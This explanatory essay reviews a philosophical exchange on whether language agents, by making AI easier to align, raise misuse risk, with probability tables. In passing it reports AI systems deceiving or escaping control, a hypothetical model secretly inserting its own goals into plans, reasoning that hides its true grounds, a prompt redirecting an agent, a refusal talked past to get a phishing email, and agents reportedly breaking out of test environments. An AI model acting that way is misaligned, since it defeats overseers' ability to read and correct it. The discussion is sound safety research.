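# Kirk-Giannini's "Is Alignment Unsafe?": does making AI easier to align raise the risk from AI?

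## 2023: the case that language agents make AI safer, and an early warning about obedient AI

*Is Alignment Unsafe?* is a four-page commentary by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, published in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* in 2024. It is a reply to Inchul Yum's *Language Agents and Malevolent Design* (2024), where Yum argues that easier alignment also helps malicious people and so probably does more harm than good. Kirk-Giannini grants that there may be such a tradeoff but denies that Yum has shown the net effect to be bad.

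Aligning an AI system means making it pursue what the people it serves intend. Whether the intentions that count are the user's, the developer's or society's is part of the dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at virtually all cognitive work. In a misalignment catastrophe, humans lose control of an AI system and disaster follows. In a misuse catastrophe, the system causes a disaster because its users want it to. Alignment research aims to prevent losses of control, and Yum asks how the same research affects the odds of deliberate harm.

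The exchange goes back to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's August 2023 paper, *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. Language agents were a type of program then only a few months old.

### How a language agent works

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces more text. By itself, it doesn't form lasting memories or carry out long plans. A language agent is a program built around such a model. It keeps files of ordinary sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, goals and plans, and it repeatedly calls the model to update those files and choose the next action.

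Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example comes from *Generative Agents*, in which Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) filled a small simulated town called Smallville with 25 agents running on ChatGPT. Each agent starts as a one-paragraph description. John Lin, for instance, runs the pharmacy, has a wife who teaches at a college and a son who studies music, and likes to talk about local politics with a colleague. The program splits the paragraph into separate statements and stores them as the agent's first memories.

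From then on the agent runs in a loop. At each time step the game sends it a description of whatever is nearby, and the program adds every item, with the time, to a long list called the memory stream. The list soon outgrows what the model can take in at once, so the program scores all the memories against the present situation and passes on only the best. The score is a plain sum of three numbers, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

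score = recency + importance + relevance

The program multiplies a memory's recency score by 0.995 for every game hour since it last retrieved the memory, so a memory untouched for a day keeps about 89 percent of its score before rescaling. The model rates the event's importance from 1 to 10; it gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush on a date. To measure relevance, the program turns the memory and the current situation into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and computes how closely the two vectors point in the same direction.

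With only raw observations in memory, the agent playing a student named Klaus Mueller made a poor choice when a user asked which acquaintance he would spend an hour with. It picked a dormitory neighbor whom Klaus passed often but hardly knew. Park and colleagues therefore added a step called reflection. Two or three times a game day, the program gives the model the latest 100 records, prompts it for larger questions they could answer, and stores the conclusions as new memories with pointers to the evidence. With reflections, Klaus chose Maria, who also does research. Park and colleagues also used planning, because without it Klaus ate lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at one. The model drafts each day in five to eight chunks, then splits those into hours and the hours into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. If something unexpected happens, the model either continues the plan or rewrites the rest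 of it.

In the main demonstration, Park and colleagues gave one agent the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party and another a crush on Klaus. The agents spread invitations over two days, and five of them came to the café on time.

It was also very easy to redirect an agent. When a user posed as John Lin's "inner voice" and told him to run for office, he became a candidate. The experiment had 100 people rank the agents' answers to interview questions by how believable they were, but it didn't test whether the agents were safe. The agents' most common errors included failing to retrieve the right memories and embellishing the ones they had, which is a reason for caution about proposals to keep an AI system safe by reading its files.

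### Three problems that readable goals might ease

That is more or less what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose. They start from how engineers usually build an AI system with deep learning. The engineers write a mathematical function that scores the system's behavior, and a learning algorithm adjusts a neural network to improve the score. Sometimes the function fails to capture what the engineers want, a problem known as reward misspecification. In 2017, Popov and colleagues wanted a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, since a stacked brick sits higher. The system instead learned to flip the red brick over, which raised its underside without stacking it.

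With a language agent, nobody has to write that function. The engineer gives the instruction in English, and the language model uses common sense about bricks and stacking to work out a plan. This helps, but it moves some of the problem into the language model, which developers train partly on human approval. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite evidence that models trained this way tend to tell users what they expect to hear. A language agent built on such a model inherits this tendency, along with whatever else the model has learned.

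Goal misgeneralization happens when a system is scored correctly but still learns the wrong goal, because the two goals went together during training. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to one with few chests and many keys, it kept collecting keys for their own sake. A language agent with "open the chests" among its written goals, and a note that keys open chests, would stop collecting keys once it had enough.

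There are awkward cases here too, some of which the two philosophers raise themselves. InstructGPT, a language model whose training rewarded helpful answers to harmless questions, explained how to steal without getting caught. They also imagine a language agent that is mining the seabed, out of contact with its overseers, when it finds an unknown, intelligent form of life. They admit there is a real danger that it would keep mining. They reply that a human might do the same, which is fair, but that is a much weaker claim than saying language agents avoid the problem.

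The last problem is uninterpretability, which means that people often cannot tell why a neural network does what it does. When AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, made its 37th move in one match, live commentators thought it was a mistake, but it proved pivotal. Nobody could have asked the program for its reasons. With a language agent, an overseer can open the file and read the goal and the plan. The underlying network is still opaque, but so are human neurons, and people still understand one another in terms of beliefs and desires.

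This argument depends on whether the written plan really drives the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a future model, "GPT-10", that develops its own goals and secretly works them into its plans for a party. They reply that the model does not know its outputs steer an agent, and that any long-term scheme would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where people could read it. The point about memory still has some force, but the claim that the model is ignorant is much less convincing now than it was in 2023, when people built agents around general chat models. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that language-model agents have since become the focus of the leading AI laboratories, and there is little reason to expect a model developed for that work to stay ignorant of it.

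They also discuss a finding by Turpin and colleagues (2023) that the reasoning models write out sometimes omits what actually swayed their answer, such as a hint in the question. They reply that nobody would give an agent biased prompts, and that they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. This reply seems weak, because a working agent reads all sorts of text that its owner did not write, and some of that text will contain hints.

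### The numbers

To estimate how much difference language agents make, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use a calculation from Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith split the route to disaster by 2070 into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. The first two are that people will be able to build powerful AI systems that plan and understand power (65 percent), and that they will have strong incentives to do so (80 percent). Multiplying all six probabilities gives about 5 percent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini want the risk given AGI, so they keep only the last four claims and work through two examples of how language agents might change their probabilities.

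| Claim, given AGI and the claims above it | Carlsmith | With large cuts | With modest cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that is safe from power-seeking is much harder to build than similar AGI that is not | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet situations in which they seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This destroys humanity's long-term potential | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
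| Misalignment catastrophe | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The reasoning behind the cuts is qualitative. Plain-language goals, with side constraints such as "Do not harm humans", make safe systems much easier to build and leave fewer situations in which they go wrong. Readable plans make it much easier to catch an agent that is seeking power, and a weaker AI system could even do the checking. The large cuts divide the building and disempowerment figures by ten and halve the one in between, which lowers the risk 200-fold. The modest cuts halve the building and disempowerment figures and reduce the one in between by a quarter, which lowers the risk about fivefold. The overall estimate falls between these examples, at a reduction of about one order of magnitude.

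These estimates were two philosophers' judgments in 2023, and they rested on Carlsmith's own judgments from 2021. Carlsmith called the original estimate highly unstable, and got anything from about 1 to about 40 percent by using low or high inputs. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised the overall figure from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent. If the two claims that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini drop kept their old probabilities, the new figure implies a risk given AGI of more than 19 percent, so their starting point of 10 percent was already out of date when they used it.

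The cut to the disempowerment figure also looks too generous because it applies only if safe AGI has proved hard to build and systems have sought power anyway. In that case, language agents have probably disappointed or developers have not used them much, so readable plans are less likely to prevent disempowerment. Carlsmith warns of this problem, that people who multiply such chains of probabilities fail to imagine the earlier claims being true. The argument still supports a lower risk, and perhaps one as low as in the modest example, but a 200-fold reduction is hard to believe.

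The figures also leave out misuse. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say at the outset that they are estimating the risk of a misalignment catastrophe, not of what they call a malicious actor catastrophe. Carlsmith's total likewise excludes scenarios in which AI empowers the wrong humans. A reader could therefore accept every number in the table and still not know whether language agents make the world safer. Yum addresses this gap. A commenter on the first public version, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wrote for an essay contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, had already come close to this point by asking what would happen afterwards if language agents worked out as hoped.

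### Friederich on AI that obeys

In March 2023, five months before the language-agent paper, Friederich argued in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* that success at alignment would itself be dangerous. Friederich uses "alignment" in a narrow sense common among researchers, in which an aligned system always tries to do what its operators want, whatever that may be. If such a system also far outthinks any human, and a few people control the only one or one of very few, they may hold more power than any present technology gives anyone, including nuclear weapons.

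The operators might use it as a weapon. They might also set up a lasting dictatorship, using automated surveillance against opponents at home and military superiority against those abroad. Or a dictator might hand the system more and more of the work of ruling until nobody can take it back, in which case misuse leads to loss of control. Friederich calls each of these stories extremely speculative and bases the argument on how long the danger from an obedient AGI lasts. It lasts as long as the AGI does, because even if the first operators are benevolent, power may corrupt them or other people may replace them. The danger of misalignment, by contrast, is greatest while people are still learning to align AGI and falls to almost nothing once they can.

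If the risk of catastrophic abuse stays at 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one such abuse within a century is about 63 percent, but if institutions keep lowering the yearly risk, the total may stay small. Friederich doubts that they can. Rival operators might deter each other, but deterrence would be unreliable because covert attacks by AI don't cross a clear line as a nuclear strike does. A law might reserve AGI for elected leaders under strict rules, but if a leader broke those rules, the AI would not resist, much like an army that puts its leader's wishes above the law.

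Friederich's alternative is AGI that answers to no particular operator. It would respect human rights, resist anyone who tried to seize it, and have a social standing somewhat like that of universities or a constitutional court. Friederich concedes that some would call this alignment in a broader sense. They would have a point, because someone would still have to give the system those goals and make sure it kept them. Building it would take much of the same technical skill as building an obedient system.

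Friederich does not claim to know whether misalignment or the concentration of power is the greater danger, though the right policy depends on the answer. If misalignment is, democracies should slow AGI development to give researchers time. If the concentration of power is, they should start regulating developers at once, before anyone has an obedient AGI to give up. Anyone who accepts even the modest version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's cuts to the risk of misalignment has some reason to worry more about the concentration of power, because who operates AI matters more when AI is less likely to escape its operators' control.

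## August 2024: Yum's argument that easier alignment helps malicious actors

Yum, a philosopher at Ohio State University, calls Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's proposal the "language agent strategy" and grants that it plausibly makes alignment easier. But if an engineer can give an AI system a good goal by writing it in English, a terrorist group can just as easily give it a bad one.

Yum expects this conflict to arise for any method that makes AI easier to align. In 2023, Friederich worried about a few operators controlling the only obedient AGI, but Yum worries more about how many people could build a dangerous system. In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung combined arguments of this kind with the standard case against misaligned AI to form a dilemma.

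### The Argument from Easy Alignment

Yum sets the argument out in three premises and a conclusion, which run roughly as follows:

- P1. Language agents make it easier to align AI systems with human intentions.
- P2. If so, they also make it easier to align AI systems with intentions that are likely to harm humanity.
- P3. If so, people are more likely to develop harmful systems of this sort, and the language agent strategy probably does humanity more harm than good.
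- C. So people are more likely to develop such systems, and the strategy probably does more harm than good.

Yum spends little time on P1 because Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini set out to show it, and denying it would defeat their own case. But readers who doubt that an agent's written plans drive its behavior can deny P1, and they will expect both less benefit and less misuse from language agents. Yum tries to cover this case by adding that the risk rises even if people merely believe that alignment has become easier. That is plausible, but a group that wrongly thinks it can control its agent risks a misalignment catastrophe as much as a misuse one.

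P2 looks almost trivial, since making it easier to give AI systems goals in general should make it easier to give them harmful ones. Yum's example is someone who wants the public to believe something false and can now produce thousands or millions of fake news articles, all slanted exactly as they want. Yampolskiy (2015) made a similar point in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*. He predicted off-the-shelf AI software with a "just add goals" design and thought it would make it much easier to order an AI to do harm.

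Yum's premise also covers people who aren't villains, such as teenagers out to make trouble, drunk people who give reckless instructions, and a well-meaning person who builds an AI to help a political party without knowing that malicious people run the party. Yum defines the dangerous intentions by their likely results, so there is no need to decide whose motives are wicked, which can be hard. Yampolskiy points out that people in the West would see an AI that the Islamic State built to enforce its law as malevolent, and the Islamic State would see an AI built to enforce liberal democracy the same way.

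The argument depends mostly on P3, which joins two claims. One is that people will build more harmful systems. Yum points to strong incentives: armies want autonomous weapons, some governments want to control their populations, and criminals want to exploit legal loopholes. Even countries that only want to defend themselves may get drawn into an arms race. A system that does what its user wants is also more useful than one that doesn't, so dangerous people will want it too.

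Yum also claims that the resulting harm would be grave enough to make the whole strategy too risky to be worth pursuing. AI systems had already beaten the best human Go player and passed the bar exam, and Yum expects malicious people to use such abilities for malware that changes to evade detection, weapons that choose their own targets, and deepfakes. The damage grows as people come to depend on AI. For instance, someone who designs or hacks an AI companion could extract private information from its user or manipulate the user through their emotional bond with it.

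All this makes it likely that easier alignment would lead to more misuse, some of it serious. But it doesn't yet show that the harm would exceed the good, just as the fact that cheap cars help bank robbers get away doesn't show that cheap cars are bad for the world.

In the paper's introduction, Yum limits the "official claim" to the increased risk of harmful systems, and adds that this doesn't imply that language agents would be bad overall. Yum describes the case for an overall bad effect as more speculative, and later as closer to futurology than to philosophy. But P3 and the conclusion both include the claim that the overall effect would be bad, so a reader who accepts only the official claim has to reject the argument as Yum states it.

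### Would the harm outweigh the good?

To compare the good with the bad, Yum lists seven positive and seven negative outcomes that language agents could bring about or speed up. Yum offers them as a sample of the best and worst possibilities, and notes that other technologies could lead to them too. They include these:

| Area | Good outcomes | Bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Better detection and diagnosis of cancer | Advanced bioweapons |
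| Social and emotional life | AI companions for people who struggle with their mental health | Surveillance everywhere, at the cost of privacy and civil liberties |
| Law enforcement and security | Software that helps police anticipate and prevent crimes | More scams and cyberattacks |
| Work and the economy | Higher productivity and growth | Job losses, greater inequality and manipulated markets |

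Several of the bad outcomes on Yum's list have little to do with malicious users. Companies can automate jobs without any ill will. AI systems are vulnerable to inputs designed to make them fail, but that is a flaw in the systems, not something a well-aligned system does for its user. Kirk-Giannini's reply raises the bigger problem that the list leaves out a misalignment catastrophe.

Yum gives three reasons to think that the bad outcomes would outweigh the good ones. One is that some of the bad outcomes could be permanent. A bioweapon might kill everyone in a single event, while none of the good outcomes would guarantee humanity's survival or endless prosperity. Yum draws here on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed,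 and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. Humanity hasn't yet drawn a black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

Bostrom's main illustration supposes that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some glass and a metal object. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, Szilard would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. A government could close every university physics department, but some of the dismissed physicists would work out the reason. Spies or careless employees would leak the secret, or scientists abroad would discover it. Before long, somebody would be destroying cities. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very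 hard to produce.

Yum claims only that language agents may be a good deal darker than earlier technologies, not that they are a black ball. Yum also states the hypothesis more loosely than Bostrom does, as the claim that the risk of catastrophic misuse outpaces safeguards as technology advances. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from its present condition of limited policing, weak global governance and widely varying motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and even if it is, it doesn't follow that language agents are close to being a black ball.

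The comparison with easy nuclear weapons is also imperfect. In Bostrom's story, the easy step gives people the entire weapon. Easier alignment makes an AI system more obedient, but the system can kill millions only if it is capable enough and has access to the right materials. Yum's analogy therefore hardly applies to weak systems, but it fits better as AI gets more powerful.

Yum also argues that bad actors face fewer obstacles. A tool that detects cancer or guides people with impaired vision must pass testing and approval, and the public may distrust it. Criminals can skip all of that, so harmful uses may spread first even if the beneficial ones have more potential. In a footnote, Yum adds that early investment in a technology tends to favor attackers, citing Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). But in that paper's simple models of ground invasions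 and of cyberattacks on software flaws, more investment favors the attacker only when investment is low, and favors the defender when it is high enough. This later shift toward the defender matters because Yum wants to show that the bad effects may outweigh the good ones in the long run.

The remaining reason is that causing harm is easier than maintaining a benefit. Once someone develops a bioweapon, returning to the earlier level of safety is extremely hard. By contrast, a diagnostic system needs constant work because new forms of cancer may emerge, and so does predictive policing because criminals will look for gaps in it. This argument is convincing for bioweapons but less so for most of the list, because attackers also have to maintain what they build. The malware Yum describes, for example, has to keep mutating because defenders learn to detect it.

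Yum's fallback argument is that uncertainty about the net effect is enough reason to worry, unless there are compelling grounds to expect more good than harm. That seems right, but it is much weaker than the claim that the strategy is probably harmful. The argument also applies to the alternative, since someone who can't tell what would happen if developers gave up language agents and built less readable systems should worry about that too.

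### Four objections

Yum doubts that developers could restrict language agents to responsible people, partly because societies have a poor record of containing powerful technologies. Algorithms are hard to keep secret, and hackers often get into software projects and steal or alter the code. It is also hard to know whom to trust, because malicious people can behave well until they have clearance. Yum calls this a "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for an AI that seems benign until it is ready to take over. Honest people also make mistakes, and may build a system for a criminal group that poses as a legitimate one.

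Newer evidence mostly favors Yum on this point. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, scored as well on cyber abilities as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A company that restricts access to its strongest model therefore delays malicious actors' access to similar abilities, but not by much. However, restrictions can also apply to things other than AI. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA, so that not just anyone could buy a machine that makes it. This would hinder someone trying to build a bioweapon, however obedient their AI was. In answering the objection, Yum considers only restrictions on language agents.

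A different remedy is to build the model to refuse harmful requests. Yum replies that people will keep looking for ways around any such measure, and that language agents could help them look. Existing safeguards had not held up well. In 2023, a journalist soon got ChatGPT to write a convincing phishing email, though it had refused at first. Yum grants that safeguards can help, citing the image generator DALL-E, whose protections make inappropriate pictures much harder to produce.

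Both remedies, access control and further training of the model, are now standard. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from August 2026, counts them among five current practices. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, reports huge strides in safeguards but also that every system tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. Yum was therefore right that safeguards can be bypassed, but they can still stop many malicious users without hindering honest ones. To the extent that they do, society gets easier alignment with less of the extra misuse.

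Yum next considers the objection that misaligned AI is already so dangerous that evil goals may add little risk. In Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI with the seemingly harmless goal of making paperclips uses up the Earth's resources to make more of them. Yum answers that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, like a program for writing Christmas carols that produced nonsense, whereas a system with a destructive purpose is almost always dangerous. Its makers can also choose from a wide range of harms. Yum cites Yampolskiy's view that deliberate malevolent design is the most important problem in AI safety, because a designer who wants an evil AI can include every other kind of fault on purpose.

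This is the weakest of the four answers. Kirk-Giannini objects that people who fear misalignment have far more capable systems in mind, and the carol program now looks outdated as an example. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, cites recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems. Yum can still say that malicious users would add to the danger, but that only returns to the official claim.

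The last objection is that malicious people can already get AI to do much of what they want, so easier alignment would mainly help well-meaning people. Yum replies that language agents lower the barrier most for people who can't program, and that the general public is already causing harm with AI. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release on the news agency AAP's site, gives this some support by describing underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI tools to less skilled attackers.

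Yum is less sure about powerful organizations, but thinks they would benefit too. A group that wants AI to help it make a bioweapon might hold back for fear of an accident. If it can read the agent's plans, it may feel safe enough to go ahead, which is dangerous whether or not the feeling is justified. Yum's argument treats the main safety advantage of language agents as a reason for concern. Readable plans can also expose a malicious user if the agent runs on the computers of a company that checks the plans, but not if the group runs the agent on its own machines.

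### Yum's advice

Yum writes that developing language agents "might not be the best course of action", but calls it too rash to conclude that people should avoid them entirely. Yum recommends using different tools against harm that comes from AI systems and harm that comes from their users. For example, keeping GPT-4 from repeating racial stereotypes in its training data is a different task from keeping it from writing racist jokes for a user who asks for them.

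Yum also wants researchers to study how the risks of AI affect each other, and criticizes Yampolskiy for arguing that malevolent design matters more than alignment without asking how work on one affects the other. Yum ends with some hope that people can ease the alignment problem without making other dangers catastrophically worse. This fits badly with the conclusion that the language agent strategy probably does more harm than good. If better safeguards could change that result, the strategy's likely effect depends on whether people will develop them in time, and Yum doesn't estimate how likely that is.

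## Late 2024: Kirk-Giannini's reply, and how far it succeeds

Kirk-Giannini replied to Yum in the same journal within months. He began by agreeing that malicious use is a second serious source of risk from advanced AI, and that reducing the risk of a misalignment catastrophe may well increase the risk of malicious use. Neither point contradicts the 2023 estimate, which did not cover misuse.

The two philosophers disagree about the net effect. Yum concludes that the language agent strategy is probably net safety-negative, meaning it makes a safe outcome less likely overall. Nearly everyone who works on AI safety assumes, perhaps mistakenly, that alignment does the opposite. To show how deep this assumption goes, Kirk-Giannini cites philosophers who think AI systems might be sentient. They worry that controlling these systems could be wrong, and that human safety would suffer if people stopped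 controlling them.

### What to compare with what

Kirk-Giannini's main complaint is about method. To judge an alignment strategy, one has to ask how likely a safe outcome is if people adopt it, and how likely it is under some baseline, the course of events that would otherwise happen. The strategy is probably good for safety if

P(safe, given the strategy) > P(safe, given the baseline)

For simplicity, Kirk-Giannini takes a baseline in which AI research continues at its normal rate and nobody adopts any alignment strategy.

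This may sound too obvious to need saying, but Yum's argument doesn't follow it. Yum lists good and bad things that well-aligned AI could bring, and argues that the bad ones outweigh the good ones. That might tell us whether advanced AI is good for the world, but much of the list would come true with or without better alignment. What matters for each item is the difference that alignment makes to how likely it is and how good or bad it would be. If p is an outcome's probability and v is its value, which is negative for harms, then

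effect of alignment = the sum, over all outcomes, of (p × v with alignment) − (p × v at baseline)

Even a terrible outcome adds nothing to this sum if it is equally likely and equally bad either way. Yum partly recognizes this but still weighs the outcomes themselves. If language agents mainly make these outcomes happen sooner, the argument should weigh the effect of that speedup instead.

Cancer detection is an easy case because it depends mainly on progress in computer vision, which Kirk-Giannini expects whether or not anyone solves the alignment problem. Yum's source for the entry is a 2022 review of AI techniques for detecting breast cancer, published the year before Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini proposed language agents as a safety measure. So the test more or less removes this benefit. It removes good entries as well as bad ones, so it isn't a trick for making alignment look better.

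Kirk-Giannini treats surveillance the same way, but the argument is less convincing here. Cameras and facial recognition software don't need AGI. However, a government that wants AI to read everyone's messages, decide who is disloyal and act on it needs a system that follows its wishes on matters of judgment, for years, with little supervision. That requires alignment, and the result would be close to the automated police state that Friederich feared. Surveillance should therefore keep some weight in the sum, though less than Yum gives it.

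Kirk-Giannini concedes the most on bioweapons. If alignment makes advanced bioweapons easier to develop, it plausibly raises the risk of a catastrophe, though it's hard to say by how much. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that making such a weapon takes laboratory skill and equipment that most would-be attackers can't get and that an obedient chatbot doesn't supply. But they also note that AGI would by definition be able to do massive damage this way, since groups of very capable humans already can.

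Yum leaves misalignment catastrophe out of the table. This may be because the table's heading limits it to outcomes of "powerfully aligned AI", and an AI system that has escaped human control doesn't fit that description. But the main reason to adopt the language agent strategy is to make such an escape less likely. A lower chance of catastrophe belongs among the good outcomes, and could easily be the biggest of them.

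Putting the entry back also weakens some of Yum's reasons for pessimism, although Kirk-Giannini doesn't spell this out. Yum argues that some of the harms are permanent and none of the benefits are. But if a rogue AI would have destroyed humanity, preventing that is a permanent benefit. Yum also says that regulation and public distrust delay beneficial uses of AI while criminals proceed. That is true of a cancer test, but developers can build a safer agent without waiting for regulatory approval.

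According to Kirk-Giannini, Yum needs an argument that alignment would add more expected harm from things like bioweapons than it would remove from things like a rogue AI destroying humanity.

### Comic failures and competent ones

Yum does discuss Bostrom's paperclip AI in the text, and comes closest to such an argument when claiming that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly. Besides the nonsense carols, Yum mentions translation software that garbled a name, a virtual assistant that gave an unhelpful answer about where some cheese was, and an image program that merged photos in bizarre ways. Kirk-Giannini agrees that if misalignment were sure to be this benign, nobody should accept more misuse to reduce it. But the people who worry about misalignment are thinking of advanced agents that competently do things nobody intended.

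Translation software that garbles a name has failed through incompetence, whereas the system that flipped the Lego brick and the one that kept collecting keys were quite competent at doing the wrong thing. They were also harmless, but mostly because they had only bricks and keys to work with. The mistakes of weak systems are therefore poor evidence about the mistakes strong ones would make.

So Kirk-Giannini is right to dismiss the comic examples. But this doesn't show that a competent misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe, which is open to serious doubt. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss Sharadin's (2024) objection that extreme power generally does little more for an AI system's goals than moderate power would, and that trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks as well as benefits. They also consider the possibility that AGI will act on a bundle of competing habits, with no single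 goal to maximize.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that taking over would take little effort for a sufficiently superior system, and that people have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals, for which more power is nearly always useful. A system that learned its behavior as habits could still plan. They think these replies make the argument for an AI takeover credible, but they don't claim to have established it. Someone who sides with Sharadin will think a misalignment catastrophe is much less likely, and will have less reason to accept extra misuse to prevent one.

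### How much extra misuse would be too much?

The following illustration is not in Kirk-Giannini's paper, but it shows what the test demands. Let m be the chance of a misalignment catastrophe, and u the chance of a misuse catastrophe if there is no misalignment catastrophe. Then

P(safe) = (1 − m)(1 − u)

Because u already assumes that no misalignment catastrophe happens, the formula doesn't require the two risks to be independent.

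Suppose m starts at 10 percent, the figure for the risk given AGI that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini took from Carlsmith, and u starts at 5 percent, a number chosen for the example. The chance of a safe outcome is then 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent. If language agents reduce m to 1 percent, alignment makes a safe outcome less likely only when 0.99 × (1 − u) is below 0.855, which happens once u rises above about 13.6 percent. Misuse would have to become more than two and a half times as likely for Yum's conclusion to be true.

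Other starting points give other thresholds:

| Alignment reduces m | u starts at | Alignment is net safety-negative if u rises above |
|---|---|---|
| from 10% to 1% | 5% | 13.6% |
| from 10% to 1.9% | 5% | 12.8% |
| from 10% to 8% | 5% | 7.1% |
| from 2% to 0.2% | 5% | 6.7% |
| from 10% to 1% | 20% | 27.3% |

A reader who thinks the risk of a misalignment catastrophe is only 2 percent, and who accepts the same tenfold reduction, gets a threshold of 6.7 percent. Misuse then needs to become only about a third more likely to cancel the benefit. A tenfold reduction removes 9 percentage points of risk when the starting risk is 10 percent, but only 1.8 when it is 2 percent. As a rule of thumb, alignment can add slightly fewer percentage points of misuse risk than it removes of misalignment risk before it does more harm than good.

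In the row where m falls only to 8 percent, alignment only partly works. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a partly aligned system might be nearly as likely to take over as a misaligned one, yet obedient enough to help someone cause a catastrophe, since that person may need to succeed only once.

The total chance of a misuse catastrophe can also rise without alignment helping anyone malicious, because humanity is more likely to survive long enough to face misuse. If u stays at 5 percent while m falls from 10 to 1 percent, the total rises from 4.5 to 4.95 percent. An increase with this cause gives little reason to leave AI misaligned.

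### What can still be said for Yum

Yum's CV from mid-2026 lists no published response to Kirk-Giannini's reply, and the only paper it lists as under review is about pain. Yum presented the original paper at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in 2025. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists Kirk-Giannini's reply as the only work that cites Yum's paper, but that list is incomplete, since Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also cite the paper.

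A rejoinder could have pointed out that Kirk-Giannini shows only that Yum hasn't supported the pessimistic conclusion, not that it is false. Kirk-Giannini claims only that there are reasons for skepticism. Neither philosopher estimates how likely a misuse catastrophe is, with or without language agents. Someone who expects u to jump from 5 to 20 percent once anybody can direct an AGI in plain English can accept every step of the reply and still agree with Yum.

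The reply also changes its measure partway through. Kirk-Giannini begins with the probability of a safe outcome and later turns to expected disutility, which takes into account how bad each catastrophe would be. The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose that easier alignment lowers m from 10 to 1 percent but raises u from 5 to 20 percent. The probability of a safe outcome then falls from 85.5 to 79.2 percent. But expected harm also falls if a misuse catastrophe is on average a fifth as bad as a misalignment catastrophe, perhaps because it kills many people but leaves the survivors in charge of their future. If a misalignment catastrophe counts as 1 unit of harm, expected harm drops from about 0.11 to 0.05.

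The reverse can happen too. If u rises only to 10 percent, the chance of a safe outcome rises to 89.1 percent. But if the typical misuse catastrophe would be a lasting tyranny, and twice as bad as a misalignment catastrophe, expected harm also rises, from 0.19 to about 0.21. Expected harm seems the better measure, because the end of humanity is worse than a pandemic that kills a tenth of it, but it is much harder to estimate.

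Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, give an extreme case in which fewer disasters doesn't mean less harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall, and who asks for chalk when she is 4 feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher before she falls, so it could turn a few broken bones into a death. AI safety measures may be like the chalk. If AI is certain to fail at some point, if failures get worse as AI gets more powerful, and if safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful, then people should expect those measures to make things worse, even without malicious users.

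Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and ask which premise people who favor AI safety would reject. Anyone who accepts the numbers in the table will reject the premise that failure is certain. But by failure Cappelen and colleagues mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, which is far more likely than the loss of humanity's future that Carlsmith was estimating. They doubt that safety can keep up with the danger, because it depends on fallible people and devices, and because near-perfect safety takes precision while damage doesn't. Their argument is most worrying for measures that delay small disasters without preventing large ones. Readable goals and plans are meant to prevent the large ones, so the comparison with chalk fits well if they merely hide the problem for a while, but not if they work.

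Whether an alignment strategy improves safety also depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that alignment at the normal pace of research gives an m of 1 percent and a u of 10 percent. The chance of a safe outcome is then 89.1 percent, higher than the 85.5 percent in Kirk-Giannini's baseline. If governments could instead slow AI development, and the extra time brought m down to 3 percent and u to 4 percent, the chance would be 93.1 percent. The same alignment strategy would then be good for safety compared with carrying on as normal but bad compared with slowing down. People could also slow down and work on alignment at the same time, which is the option to examine for anyone able to bring about a slowdown.

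A baseline with no alignment strategy is also rather artificial. Companies were training their models to follow instructions before anyone proposed language agents as a safety measure. An engineer choosing between language agents and another method wants to know how the two compare.

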